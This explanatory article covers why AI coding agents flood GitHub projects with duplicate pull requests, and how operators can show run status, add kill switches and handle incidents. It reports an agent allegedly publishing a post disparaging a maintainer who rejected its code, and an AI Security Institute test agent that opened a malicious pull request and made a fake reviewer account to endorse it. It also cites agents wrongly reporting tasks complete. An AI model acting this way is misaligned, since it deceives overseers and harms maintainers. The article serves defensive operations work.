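# Stopping AI agents that flood a project: status visibility, kill switches and incident playbooks

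## Agents that submit work to shared projects, and who can stop them

An AI agent is an AI model inside a program that lets it use tools and take many steps without a person approving each one. Programmers use agents mainly to write software, much of which is kept in repositories, shared stores of code to which many people can propose changes. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest site that hosts repositories. An agent that runs on a timer, or in several copies at once, can send a repository the same unwanted change many times before anyone notices. Stopping it can be awkward because the people who have to deal with these changes often don't control the agent.

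Consider an agent that searches a repository for bugs each night and proposes one change for each bug it finds.

### One night's run

A timer starts the agent's program at two in the morning. The timer is the trigger, and a run lasts from the trigger until the program exits. The program downloads a fresh copy of the repository, tells the model to find and fix bugs, and gives it tools for searching and editing files and running tests. The model searches the code and finds, say, a function that crashes when a user leaves a date blank. It writes a fix, perhaps adds a test for it, and saves the edits as a commit, which is a labelled bundle of changes.

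An agent usually cannot commit directly to somebody else's project. Instead, it copies the repository to its own account, commits the change there, and opens a pull request, which asks the project to merge the change. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) identify five functions that a pull request combines. It groups changes for testing and merging, gives reviewers a place to discuss them, records the reasons for a decision, shows who proposed and who approved a change, and lets someone without write access propose one. The last function allows a stranger's agent to submit work to a project.

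A maintainer, one of the people who decide what the project accepts, reads the agent's change and the test results, then merges the pull request into the project's code or closes it, sometimes without a comment. If the agent found five bugs, the maintainer has five pull requests to read.

Many scheduled agents work this way without bothering anyone. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports merge counts for a group of them that GitHub developers Don Syme and Peli de Halleux described in January 2026. One picks the largest file over a set size each weekday and proposes a way to split it, and maintainers merged 26 of its 33 proposals. Another looks for duplicated code and had 76 of its 96 proposals merged. A person can keep up with one proposal a day, usually about a different file.

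If nobody has merged Monday's fix for the blank date by Tuesday night, the agent finds the bug again and opens a second pull request. If this continues, there are five by Friday. The extra pull requests are duplicate submissions, which repeat work that is already in the queue or that a maintainer has already rejected. The causes are mostly ordinary, such as a run that starts with no record of the previous one.

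### Who can switch off what

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and holds its credentials, the secret keys it uses to log in to GitHub and the model. Operators have the most ways to stop an agent, and each stops something different. If a timer starts the agent every night, deleting the timer prevents future runs but doesn't stop one already in progress. Ending the program stops the current run, but the timer will start another the next night. Cancelling the GitHub key leaves the program running, but it can no longer submit anything with that key. A kill switch is a control outside the agent that ends its ability to act, whatever the agent does.

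The hosting platform controls accounts and access. GitHub can suspend the agent's account or refuse its requests. It cannot stop a program on the operator's computer, so the agent may keep running and costing the operator money even while GitHub refuses its requests. If the operator runs the agent on GitHub's own servers through GitHub Actions, GitHub can also end the run.

The receiving project can control what it accepts, but it cannot end an agent's run. It can close a pull request, block the account, turn off pull requests, or cap how many an outside contributor may have open. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes the cap, which is newer than the other controls.

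In early 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected an agent's submission because the project was not accepting work from agents. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, the agent then allegedly published a blog post disparaging Shambaugh, and apologised the next day. Shambaugh could refuse the code, but only the agent's operator or whoever hosted the blog could have done anything about the post.

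Sometimes the same people run both the agent and the project that receives its work, as when a company runs a nightly agent on its own code. They then control every switch except the platform's, but the person who notices the flood still needs to know where the agent's timer is and have permission to turn it off. When the agent belongs to a stranger, the maintainer must first find that person and may have only an account name to go on.

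Using an agent to contribute to somebody else's project can be acceptable. Of the written AI policies counted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, but 74% required a human to be involved and 51% required disclosure. A nightly agent whose output nobody reads before submission would break most of those policies on its first run, even if it submitted no duplicates.

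### Cheap to send, slow to review

When the nightly agent submits a fifth copy of a fix, its operator spends a little computing time and no attention, but the maintainer still has to open the pull request. Two fixes for one bug are rarely identical, since the model may word the title differently and patch the code slightly differently each night, so someone has to compare them before calling one a duplicate. If the agent submits fixes for the same five bugs every night for ten nights, and each pull request takes 15 minutes to review, the maintainer spends twelve and a half hours to get at most five useful fixes.

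*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) calls the general condition "generation–verification asymmetry". It arises when the effort of producing one more contribution falls faster than the effort of checking one more. A maintainer has to judge whether the code runs, whether it is safe, whether the project can maintain it and who will be responsible for it.

Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a popular project used to receive two or three security reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. He estimated the work for a maintainer at two to eight unbudgeted hours. These figures are rough, but if each report takes that long, a batch of one hundred needs 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty weeks of one person's full-time work. An ordinary bug fix should take much less time, but the nightly agent can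 send more of them.

Agents have also made visible effort an unreliable guide to which contributions are worth reviewing. *You can contribute if you* (2026) models review as an investment under uncertainty, in which maintainers must decide whether to start reading a change before they know if it is worth anything. A long, tidy patch from a stranger used to suggest that somebody had spent time on it, but with almost no effort an agent can now produce a patch that looks just as careful. In a policy quoted by Treude and Baltes, the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, wrote that agents had "eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure" on careless contributions. Backpressure is an engineering term for whatever slows a sender down when the receiver is full.

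Unchecked agent submissions create work for people who did not choose to run the agent. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) gives the example of a developer who submits unchecked AI code and gains speed and a higher contribution count. The extra work falls to the reviewer who catches a test rewritten to accept broken behaviour, and to the maintainer who later traces a fault back to the change. Many of these people are volunteers. The title of *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares the effect to an attack that swamps a server with requests. One maintainer interviewed for that paper said their project had stopped assigning tasks to contributors at all. Another had blocked contributors for the first time in their project's ten years.

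Paid teams are affected too. Faros AI, which sells developer analytics, compared each client organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, across 22,000 developers. Between those periods, the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the number merged without review rose by 31.3%. Treude and Baltes cite these figures but did not reproduce them. A vendor's before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused all of the increase, but both changes are what one would expect when reviewers fall behind and leave some work waiting while other work is merged unread.

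Pull requests also put load on the platform itself. GitHub (2026) explained in an April note on its availability that a single pull request can touch file storage, automated tests, search, notifications, permissions and several databases, and that repeated requests amplify the load.

AI could in principle also do the reviewing, which would narrow the gap. Some projects have started doing this. The OpenClaw project, which develops an open-source agent, built its own bots to fight spam in its queue. Such bots seem well suited to spotting when two pull requests fix the same crash. It is harder to hand over decisions about whether to add a feature and who will maintain it in three years.

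### How many pull requests agents open

Agents drafted 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. The count comes from GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

Some sources still give a much smaller figure, 17 million a month. Treude and Baltes give it for June 2026, based on a news article from that month. The notes to an episode of AI & I, a podcast that interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer, give it for March. March fits better, because GitHub put September at roughly six times March, which would make March about 18 million. Anyone who plans for 17 million a month is therefore planning for less than a sixth of September's traffic.

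Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, points out that the 110 million is a minimum, since GitHub can count only the agents it detects. Agents often leave traces, such as a line naming them as co-author of a commit, but an operator can remove these. However, GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, where companies run agents on their own code and no outside volunteer has to read the result. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks only public repositories, found agent marks on 21% of the pull requests it sampled through the end of October. The difference in coverage may explain part of the gap between 21% and 40%. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a volunteer maintainer.

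The number of reviewers has not grown as fast as the number of pull requests. GitHub counted about 25 million merged pull requests in January 2023. At the company's conference in October 2026, Willison (2026) photographed a slide showing a monthly figure of 220 million. About 87% of pull requests started by agents change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests, according to Rojas, so there may be more to check in each.

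None of these counts measures how many agent submissions repeat earlier work. The nearest evidence comes from samples of rejected submissions. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 by hand and found that in 142 of them, nearly a quarter, a maintainer had pointed to an existing pull request that already made the same change. That category includes agents repeating a human's work as well as their own, and the study appeared in January, before the year's surge. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used a broader category that combined duplicates with outdated, abandoned and misdirected submissions. These made up 110 of 353 rejections, compared with 126 in which the code visibly failed. The share ranged from 17% for OpenAI's Codex to 45% for Devin, another coding agent. Duplication is therefore common among rejected agent work, but its frequency seems to depend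 on which agent is running and how people use it.

### A flood, a mistake, spam or a break-in

A maintainer who finds forty open pull requests from one account has to work out what kind of problem it is, because the sensible first response depends on the kind.

A single bad submission is routine. The maintainer closes it and gives a reason, and the operator may or may not learn from it. Maintainers left about a fifth of the proposals from GitHub's well-behaved agents unmerged, and that is not a reason to shut an agent down.

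Duplicate submissions can overwhelm a project even when each one is decent and the first fixes a real bug. The maintainer has to stop the source before reviewing individual items, because an agent running on a timer can submit more while the maintainer is still replying to earlier ones. That means contacting the operator and blocking the account until the operator answers. Sorting can wait, and it should leave one good copy of each fix open. Assuming ill will is seldom useful. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had long sent the project many pull requests needing "near identical review", and that AI sped this up.

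Deliberate spam needs a different response, because its sender wants the volume and asking them to stop won't work. It is more useful to report the accounts to the platform and remove whatever the sender hopes to gain. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) lists such incentives as a separate concern from review bottlenecks, and notes that AI makes bad-faith reports easier to produce wherever there is a reward. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the security reports sent to its reward programme in 2025 were legitimate. Axios reported that he shut the programme down and later reopened submissions without payment. Removing the payment is a reasonable response to people who are after money, but it would not stop a nightly agent that cannot detect that it has already reported a bug.

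A security breach may involve just one pull request. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills with internet access switched on, and one agent mistook a real project for part of the exercise. According to the institute's account, which Willison quotes, the agent created a GitHub account, opened a pull request containing malicious code, and made a second account that posed as an independent reviewer and endorsed it. The attempt failed. In a case like this, the first step is to make sure nobody merges or runs the code, and the next is to preserve the evidence and warn others. If someone has stolen an operator's key, the operator must cancel it at once. Pausing the agent wouldn't stop the thief, who can use the key from another machine.

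These cases can look alike to maintainers at first, so it is worth reading at least one of the forty pull requests closely for anything malicious before treating the batch as an accident. A new account that continues a blocked account's work would normally suggest that a person is acting on purpose. That inference is weaker after the institute's test, in which the agent opened the second account without being told to.

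## Why an agent submits the same thing again

Once a maintainer has ruled out malice, the next step is to find out why the agent is repeating itself, because a fix for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, telling the agent to check for its own open pull requests helps if it has no memory of earlier runs, but not if a faulty timer has started ten copies in the same minute, because all ten will check before any has submitted.

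The operator can often use the run record to tell the causes apart, because it stores what triggered a run, what the agent did and how the run ended. A maintainer who sees only the pull requests has less information, but can still learn a lot from when they were submitted and from which accounts.

### The agent never checks its own queue

A model starts each run with only the information the program gives it. Unless the program supplies a list of earlier submissions or tells the model to fetch one, the agent works from the project's current code, which doesn't include fixes that were submitted but not merged.

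Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, offered an agent template called "Check for bugs in the latest code". In a post on the company's forum, *Automation keeps opening duplicate PRs for the same bug*, a user reported that if nobody merged a fix before the next run, the agent filed another ticket and opened another pull request for the same bug. A maintainer who went away for a few days could return to find three to five identical pull requests.

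Cursor's staff confirmed the problem. The template had memory switched on, so the agent could have looked up its earlier work, but the prompt had no instruction to check its memory or the open pull requests. Cursor removed duplicates within a run but not between runs. Staff suggested pausing the agent or running it less often while the maintainer was away, and later wrote that a fix should have shipped.

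Suppose the nightly agent finds the same three bugs each night and nobody merges a fix for five nights. It opens 15 pull requests, and 12 of them are duplicates. The number of duplicates grows with the number of unfixed bugs and the number of nights they stay unfixed. A team that merges every fix before the next run gets no duplicates, so it may never discover the fault. When reviews are slower, duplicates lengthen the queue and slow reviews further.

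The user asked Cursor to stop the agent from opening a pull request for a bug that already had one open. This would solve the problem as reported, but the agent also has to check rejected pull requests. Otherwise, if a maintainer closes a fix because the program is meant to behave that way, the agent finds no open pull request the next night and submits the fix again.

An agent also has to look for its earlier work in the right place. *Building in Public* (2026), a blog post about a content-writing agent, describes three weeks of duplicate pull requests from an agent that didn't check where its output was stored. Once the operators understood the cause, they fixed it in about two hours. The post recommends asking "what has the agent done, and can it see all of it?"

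The run records for this fault look healthy because they show one successful run per night, each with a new pull request number. The sign of the fault is that successive runs change the same lines of the same file. The maintainer sees copies arrive from one account at the scheduled interval, and each new batch covers every bug whose fix is still unmerged.

### One trigger starts several runs

The scheduler is the program that starts the agent's runs on a timer. If it sends a start signal and gets no reply, the run may have failed to start or may only be slow to report. Engineers often have the scheduler send the signal again, at the risk of running the job twice, because for many jobs a missed run is worse than a repeated one. That choice is a poor fit for an agent that opens pull requests, because a second run can submit the same change again.

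Google added scheduling to its coding agent, Jules, in December 2025. Google's *Put routine maintenance on autopilot with Scheduled Tasks* (2025) told users to "set it and forget it". In April 2026 a user with eleven daily tasks reported that one of them, set for 2:30 in the morning, had started 12 times in one night and produced 10 near-identical pull requests. Another had started 6 times and produced 6 more, also near-identical. The following night two other tasks started 13 and 8 times.

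Those four tasks should have used four sessions, Jules's term for runs, but they used 39. The user estimated that 40 to 50 of the 200 sessions available over the two nights were lost. That is slightly more than the 35 surplus sessions, so the estimate may include a second fault, in which two finished sessions went back to the planning stage and started again.

The prompts contained no loops or retry instructions, so rewriting them would probably not have helped. The user suspected that the scheduler was resending tasks before confirming that the first run had started. This was a guess from outside Google, but it fits the observation that long tasks repeated most and quick ones ran once.

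On the second night, 14 of the 21 sessions stopped to wait for the user's reply, and only three duplicate pull requests needed closing by hand. The stalled sessions still counted against the user's allowance, so counting pull requests would have understated the problem.

SAM's developers found a similar fault in their small project, which schedules agents. The scheduler created a chat session for a task before marking the task as taken. If its alarm went off again in between, the scheduler could find the task still waiting and create another session, so one task could end up with six. Claiming the task first prevents this if only one run can claim it. A lease, which is a claim that expires unless the agent renews it, also covers the case where that run crashes.

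If the nightly agent's timer misfired and started it 12 times, and each run submitted fixes for the same three bugs, the maintainer could find 36 pull requests in the morning, 33 of them duplicates. An instruction to check the queue would prevent duplicates only from runs that started late enough for the first submissions to be there.

This fault is easy to recognise in the run records because several runs with different identifiers share one scheduled time. An operator can check for it by comparing the number of runs with the number scheduled. A maintainer sees a burst of near-identical pull requests and then nothing until the next scheduled time.

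### A retry repeats something that had worked

An agent can also repeat itself within a single run. Suppose it asks GitHub to create an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) and the connection times out. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. The request may have failed before it had any effect, may still be in progress, or may have succeeded without the result being visible yet. In all three cases, the agent may search for the issue and find nothing. If it then sends the request again, the project gets one issue in the first case and two in the others.

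How often agents submit duplicates depends on the fault. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services, including a ticket system, across 25,930 task attempts, and kept a hidden ledger of what each request had done. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of attempts, because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the service did the work but then returned a misleading server error, those rates rose to 8% and 47%.

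Checking helped much less when the original request was still in progress. In that case, the strongest models created a duplicate in 56% of attempts. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original took effect as well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate. Almost all of them were using a search whose results lagged behind events. They waited long enough for the results to cover events up to the error, but the original request took effect after the error, so they still couldn't see it.

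Li also proves that checking alone cannot always prevent duplicates. An agent that always finishes the job when a request is lost must eventually send the request again, say within ten minutes. If the request is not lost but will take effect after eleven minutes, the agent can't tell the difference during the first ten, so it sends the request again and the service acts on both. An agent that waits longer fails on a longer delay, unless the service guarantees a maximum. An idempotency key, a fixed label that lets the service recognise a repeated request, avoids the problem.

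A request can be repeated without the model deciding to retry. Software libraries often resend failed requests automatically, and when Li added this behaviour to the simulation, the share of attempts in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A network can also deliver one request twice without reporting an error. The strongest models duplicated the action in 74% of the attempts where this happened.

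These rates apply to faults that Li introduced on purpose, so an operator cannot use them to predict how many duplicates will appear in a month. GitHub refuses a second open pull request from the same branch into the same target branch. A retry that reuses the branch therefore fails harmlessly, but one that first creates a branch with a new name can get through. Issues and comments have no such check, so a maintainer is more likely to see duplicates there.

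The usual sign of a duplicate is two submissions in one run's record with a timeout or server error between them. If the network delivered a request twice, the record contains no error, and the operator has to compare what the agent meant to submit with what arrived. The agent's closing report is little help. Li found that the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the attempts that produced a duplicate.

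### Several agents pick the same task

Operators run copies of an agent in parallel to get through a backlog faster. Each copy chooses a task, works on it for perhaps twenty minutes, and then opens a pull request. Until then, the other copies cannot tell that the task is taken unless the first copy announced its choice at the start.

Copies of one model with the same prompt are unlikely to choose bugs at random. If five copies all choose the most obvious crash, four of their five pull requests are duplicates. If each copy instead chose one of ten bugs at random, they would cover about 4.1 different bugs on average, so roughly one of the five pull requests would be a duplicate.

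Agents run by strangers can also submit the same thing. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) found that six people had independently fixed the same search bug in OpenClaw. Two of them submitted their fixes under identical titles, 94 minutes apart. Four others submitted a new search feature under the same title. Bathija, who works for a company that sells AI code review, thinks contributors are converging because they use the same few coding agents. That seems likely for the identical titles, but a visible bug in a popular project would also attract several fixes from people working without AI.

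Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) describes the same pattern in Transformers, its widely used library of AI models. When someone reports a visible bug there, ten or twenty pull requests attempting the same fix often appear within hours. In another case, an issue asked for one mechanical edit across many files, and 39 contributors each sent a pull request for a different file. These weren't strictly duplicates, since the project may have wanted all 39 edits, but reviewing them separately meant making the same judgement 39 times, and one combined pull request could have replaced them.

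Matching pull requests from different accounts can also be deliberate. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Vincent Koc, one of OpenClaw's maintainers, describes people copying other contributors' pull requests to build credibility. The project displayed badges for merged work, which maintainers had been treating as a sign of trust.

Agents have many opportunities to duplicate work that is already open. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in 2,807 public repositories and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, though not necessarily from the same operator.

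The 79.4% figure measures overlap in time, not duplication. If a nightly agent opens three pull requests for three different bugs, all three may overlap, but none is a duplicate. Xu and colleagues also tried to merge one overlapping pair from each of several hundred repositories. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. This is a closer but imperfect measure of repeated work, because unrelated changes to the same lines conflict, and two fixes for one bug may touch different files and merge cleanly. The data also end in July 2025, well before the growth in agent traffic during 2026.

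In the run records, this cause appears as runs that overlap in time and share a target, each with its own legitimate trigger. If the agents belong to different people, no single operator has all the records, and the maintainer may be the first to notice, usually because several new pull requests cite the same issue number.

### Agents start other agents

A pull request can trigger another agent. Suppose each pull request from the nightly bug-fixing agent starts a review agent, the review agent files an issue for every problem it finds, and each new issue starts another run of the bug-fixing agent. The two agents can keep triggering each other indefinitely, even if both are working as designed.

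What matters is how many further runs each run starts on average. Call this number *m*, and count one fix together with its review as a run. If *m* is below 1, the expected total *T* can be worked out by noticing that each new run begins a smaller version of the same process. The total is the first run plus *m* further runs, each of which can be expected to lead to *T* runs in all:

*T* = 1 + *mT*, so *T* = 1/(1 − *m*).

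If each run starts another half the time (*m* = 0.5), the expected total is 2 runs. At *m* = 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. The formula fails at 1, where the expected total has no limit, and above 1 the expected number of runs grows with every round. If every run starts three others, successive rounds contain 1, 3, 9 and 27 runs. The total is 40 runs after three rounds beyond the first run, and 88,573 after ten.

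A small increase in *m* can therefore raise the expected total a great deal when *m* is close to 1. If an operator switches to a more thorough review model that files slightly more issues per pull request, *m* might rise from 0.8 to 0.95, which raises the expected total from 5 to 20. Another increase of that size would push *m* above 1, and the expected total would no longer be finite.

A dangerous setup can also look safe for a while, so a few quiet nights are weak evidence that *m* is below 1. Suppose each run has an even chance of starting three others or none, so *m* is 1.5. Half of all chains end with the first run, and about 62% eventually die out on their own. The rest keep growing until the budget runs out, they hit a limit or someone stops them.

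Cursor limits one loop of this kind. Its Bugbot service reviews pull requests for bugs, and a feature called Autofix starts an agent to repair what Bugbot finds. Each repair changes the code and can set off another review, which may find another bug. In the forum thread *BugBot AutoFix stopping mid pr*, a user with about 20 bugs complained that Autofix stopped after a few rounds. Cursor's staff explained that when Autofix adds its repairs to the branch under review, it starts at most three times per pull request in 24 hours, "to avoid runaway loops".

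The cap doesn't apply if the user has Autofix put its repairs in a new branch or pull request. Autofix then continues after every change, and staff warned that this leaves more pull requests to sort through. Leaving out the cap there is odd, since a loop would fill the project's queue rather than add commits to one pull request. However, the thread describes a vendor's precaution, and nobody in it reported an actual flood.

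Runs from such a chain arrive in waves that don't match any timer's schedule. If each run's record includes the ID of the run that triggered it, the operator can trace the chain to its start. If the record gives the trigger only as "new issue", the chain looks like ordinary user demand.

### What the counts of duplicates measure

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* counted 142 duplicates in a sample of 600 rejected agent pull requests, but this count does not measure floods. The sample came from 2025 data on five coding agents. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the pull requests were no longer accessible, so the duplicates make up about 25% of the 562 that the researchers could classify.

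The researchers' "duplicate" label also covers work superseded by a later submission. In one example, a maintainer closed a pull request because a newer one combined several related changes. The duplicate count may therefore include cases where no agent repeated itself. It also omits any duplicates among the 228 pull requests that received no meaningful human response.

Other studies of rejected pull requests from the same 2025 collection reached quite different figures. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked only at bug fixes and found that another pull request had already resolved the problem in 72 of 326 cases (22%). Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, also studied bug fixes but left out Codex. They classed 18 of 306 (6%) as superseded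 and could find no clear reason for rejection in 151. The share classed as superseded depends heavily on which agents the researchers include and how they treat unexplained closures.

People duplicate each other's work too. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers had chosen somebody else's solution in 9.2% of rejected agent pull requests and 15.6% of rejected human ones. The human sample contained only 109 pull requests, so the difference could be chance, but the results don't support the idea that agents were worse than people in this respect in 2025.

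*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) gives a newer count that separates the categories better. Its search of 10,000 popular repositories, up to the end of July 2026, found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. Maintainers had called 76 of them (about 4%) duplicates of a pull request that was still open. Another 18 addressed a problem somebody had already fixed, and a later pull request had superseded 12 more. In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason, so the true number of duplicates is probably higher. Two projects, Transformers and the Python library Click, supplied about 42% of the sample.

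The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. At least half of them sent only one, and the most prolific sent 52. This looks more like many people pointing agents at the same popular projects than a few scheduled agents running out of control. But the search covered only public pull requests that a maintainer had marked. The Jules user's repository was private, so its duplicates would not have appeared in any of these studies.

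## Showing what each agent is doing, has tried and has given up on

Most of the faults behind duplicate submissions leave signs in the run records, such as several runs that share one scheduled time. Those signs help only if the operator can find them quickly. When a maintainer writes to complain about eleven pull requests, the operator should be able to find out within about a minute:

- which agents are set up, and who is responsible for each
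- what each agent is working on now
- what it has submitted
- what it tried and abandoned, and why

GitHub's research group publishes a table of its experimental agents, *Agent Factory*, which lists each agent's name, the AI product behind it, its status, its schedule and the command that starts it. The table shows, for example, that an agent for investigating failures runs on Claude every six hours. It has no column for abandoned work or for an owner, so a person with a complaint would have to look elsewhere for whom to contact.

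The owner should be a named person who can turn the agent off. A team name is less useful at three in the morning.

### Run states and run records

"Running" and "finished" are too coarse, because a finished run may have opened a pull request, found no bugs, or found one and failed to fix it. These eight states separate the cases that need different responses:

| State | Meaning | Who acts next |
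|---|---|---|
| Queued | The task is waiting for an agent to start it | Nobody, unless the queue keeps growing |
| Running | An agent is working on it | Nobody, unless it overruns |
| Waiting for a person | The agent has asked a question and can't continue without an answer | The person it asked |
| Submitted | The agent has opened a pull request and GitHub has confirmed it | The maintainer |
| Nothing to do | The agent found no work, or an earlier submission already covers it | Nobody |
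| Gave up | The agent had what it needed, tried, and found no acceptable fix | The owner, who decides whether to try again |
| Blocked | The agent lacked something, such as a password or a working test server | Whoever can supply it |
| Stopped | A person, a limit or a crash ended the attempt | The owner |

Separate "blocked" and "gave up" statuses help people decide which tasks to retry. A task blocked by a missing password, for example, is worth retrying as soon as somebody supplies it, but one the agent gave up on will probably fail again in the same way unless the code or the agent has changed.

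Agents that are waiting for a person also need their own status label. The Jules sessions that stalled while waiting for a reply produced no pull request that anyone might notice.

One run of the nightly agent can submit a fix for one bug and give up on another, so each bug needs its own status. A submitted task can also become active again. Since February 2026, Jules has repaired and resubmitted its code when an automated check fails on one of its own pull requests, according to Google's *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you* (2026). The repair should stay in the original task's record, or it will look like new work.

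A useful run record contains:

- the run's ID, the agent's name, its owner, and the versions of its model and instructions
- the trigger, the scheduled and actual start times, and the ID of any run that triggered this one
- a stable label for each target, such as the file, function and error, because titles vary
- every submission, with a link, and every request whose result is unknown
- the final state, the time and cost, and the reason for ending, with evidence such as the name of a failing test
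- what would have to change before another attempt made sense
- what the maintainer eventually did with each submission, which somebody or something has to fill in later

### One night in a status table

Suppose the nightly agent started at two in the morning and its owner, Dana, looks at the table at ten past three:

| Bug | State | What happened | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on a blank date | Nothing to do | Monday's pull request, 412, is still open | Maintainer reviews 412 |
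| Page count is off by one | Submitted | Opened pull request 418 at 02:21 | Maintainer reviews 418 |
| Image loader leaks memory | Gave up | Third attempt; each fix broke the same two tests | Retry only if the loader's code changes |
| Login test fails | Blocked | The test database refused the password | Dana renews the password |
| Prices round the wrong way | Waiting for a person | The specification allows two readings; asked in issue 401 | Dana answers |
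| Search shows old results | Stopped | Reached the 20-minute limit for one bug | Dana reads the partial fix |
| Export leaves a file open | Running | Started at 03:04 | None yet |
| Menu repeats an item | Queued | Not started | None yet |

The agent has dealt with six bugs so far, but the project's list of pull requests shows only one new item. Dana couldn't tell from that list that the expired password will hold up the login fix every night until somebody renews it.

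### Why giving up needs its own record

If the agent leaves no record of its failed attempts on the image loader, the next run will find the same leak, spend another 20 minutes on it, and break the same two tests. Over 30 nights that comes to ten hours of wasted computing.

The fix that finally passes the tests may be a bigger problem than the waste. A model's output varies between attempts, and the agent submits only the attempts that pass. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a bad fix that passes. The chance of at least one such fix in 30 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The maintainer would see a plausible pull request but not the failed attempts before it.

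When a run ends without a pull request, the agent may have found no bugs, given up on four bugs, failed to download the repository or crashed before it started. These outcomes look the same from outside, and a busy owner is likely to assume the code was clean.

An agent may wrongly conclude that it can't fix a bug, and a permanent record of that conclusion would deter every later run from trying, including runs with a better model. The record should therefore state when to retry, such as when the relevant code changes, a new model is available or a person asks. But a new model isn't a reason to resubmit a fix that a maintainer has rejected.

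### How GitHub's system reports a run that submits nothing

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on a schedule or in response to events. The operator writes instructions in a text file. According to GitHub, the system converts them into a GitHub Actions job, so every agent run has ordinary job logs. The agent has no permission to change anything on GitHub directly. It requests actions, such as opening a pull request, and a separate job carries out those the operator has allowed.

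GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes four reports that an agent can make when it has nothing to submit or can't finish:

- *No action* means the agent found nothing that needed doing. It should give a reason, such as finding no bugs.
- *Missing tool* means the agent needed a function that was unavailable or that it had no permission to use.
- *Missing data* means the agent lacked information. The system can open an issue that describes the missing data, why the agent needs it and what might serve instead.
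- *Incomplete* means the agent could not complete the task because of a fault in its tools or infrastructure.

If an agent finishes without any of these reports or a submission, the system files an incomplete report itself, rather than treating the run as one with nothing to do. The report includes any cause the system can detect, such as a crashed program. An agent's first no-action call is often a trial, so the system accepts two per run and filters out empty messages such as "test" or "placeholder".

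By default, a failed run opens an issue. GitHub lists 22 common categories of failure, which separate a run that timed out from one that crashed or never started. Operators can silence categories that produce too many issues, and one of GitHub's examples silences incomplete reports to hide temporary infrastructure faults. Silencing that category would be a poor choice for the bug-fixing agent, because the expired password might be reported under it and Dana would get no issue about it.

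None of the 22 categories is only for agents that had everything they needed and still found no acceptable fix. An operator who wants to distinguish "gave up" from "blocked" would have to tell the agent to say which it was, or keep a separate record.

A no-action report can also be wrong even when it accurately reflects what the agent saw. To protect agents from malicious instructions, the system filters what they can read on public repositories. GitHub's *Example*, a guide for open-source maintainers, explains that by default an agent sees material from the project's owners, members, collaborators and some other trusted sources. If a first-time contributor has already submitted a fix from their own copy of the repository, the filter may hide it. The agent would then find no open fix and submit a duplicate. The agent's report would not show the cause, but the audit report for the run shows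 what the filter removed.

Operators can also switch on a steering issue, a GitHub page that the system creates for each run before the agent starts. People can post comments there containing the word "steer", which the agent is instructed to read while it works. If the run succeeds, the system closes the issue and links any pull request. If the run fails, the system puts the failure report in the same issue. This gives people one page where they can follow each run, but it adds an issue every night. Steering comments are a poor way to stop a run because they rely on the agent to read them and comply.

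### Looking across many runs

A duplicate is hard to spot in the record of a single run, so the operator needs to compare runs. For this, GitHub's *CLI Commands* lists one command that shows whether each agent is enabled and how its last run ended, and another, audit, that collects a run's logs into a report. According to GitHub's *Auditing Workflows*, the report covers the items the run created, its errors, any missing tools or data, and its no-action messages.

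The audit command can compare two or more runs, checking the later ones against the first for changes in the network addresses the agent contacted, the tools it used and the amount of text it processed. This helps explain why an agent suddenly costs twice as much. It is less useful for catching duplicates, because two runs that submitted the same fix could look so similar that nothing seems wrong.

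The health command reports each agent's success rate, based on whether its jobs finished properly. An agent that opened the same pull request seven nights in a row could therefore score 100%. GitHub warns that a high rate alone does not establish health. A separate option checks whether people accepted, rejected or ignored each submission, or have yet to decide. Seven submissions with none accepted would be a much better warning than the success rate.

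If the operator has changed an agent's instructions and no run has used the new version yet, the health command reports that there are no runs to judge, rather than marking the agent healthy because the old failures no longer apply.

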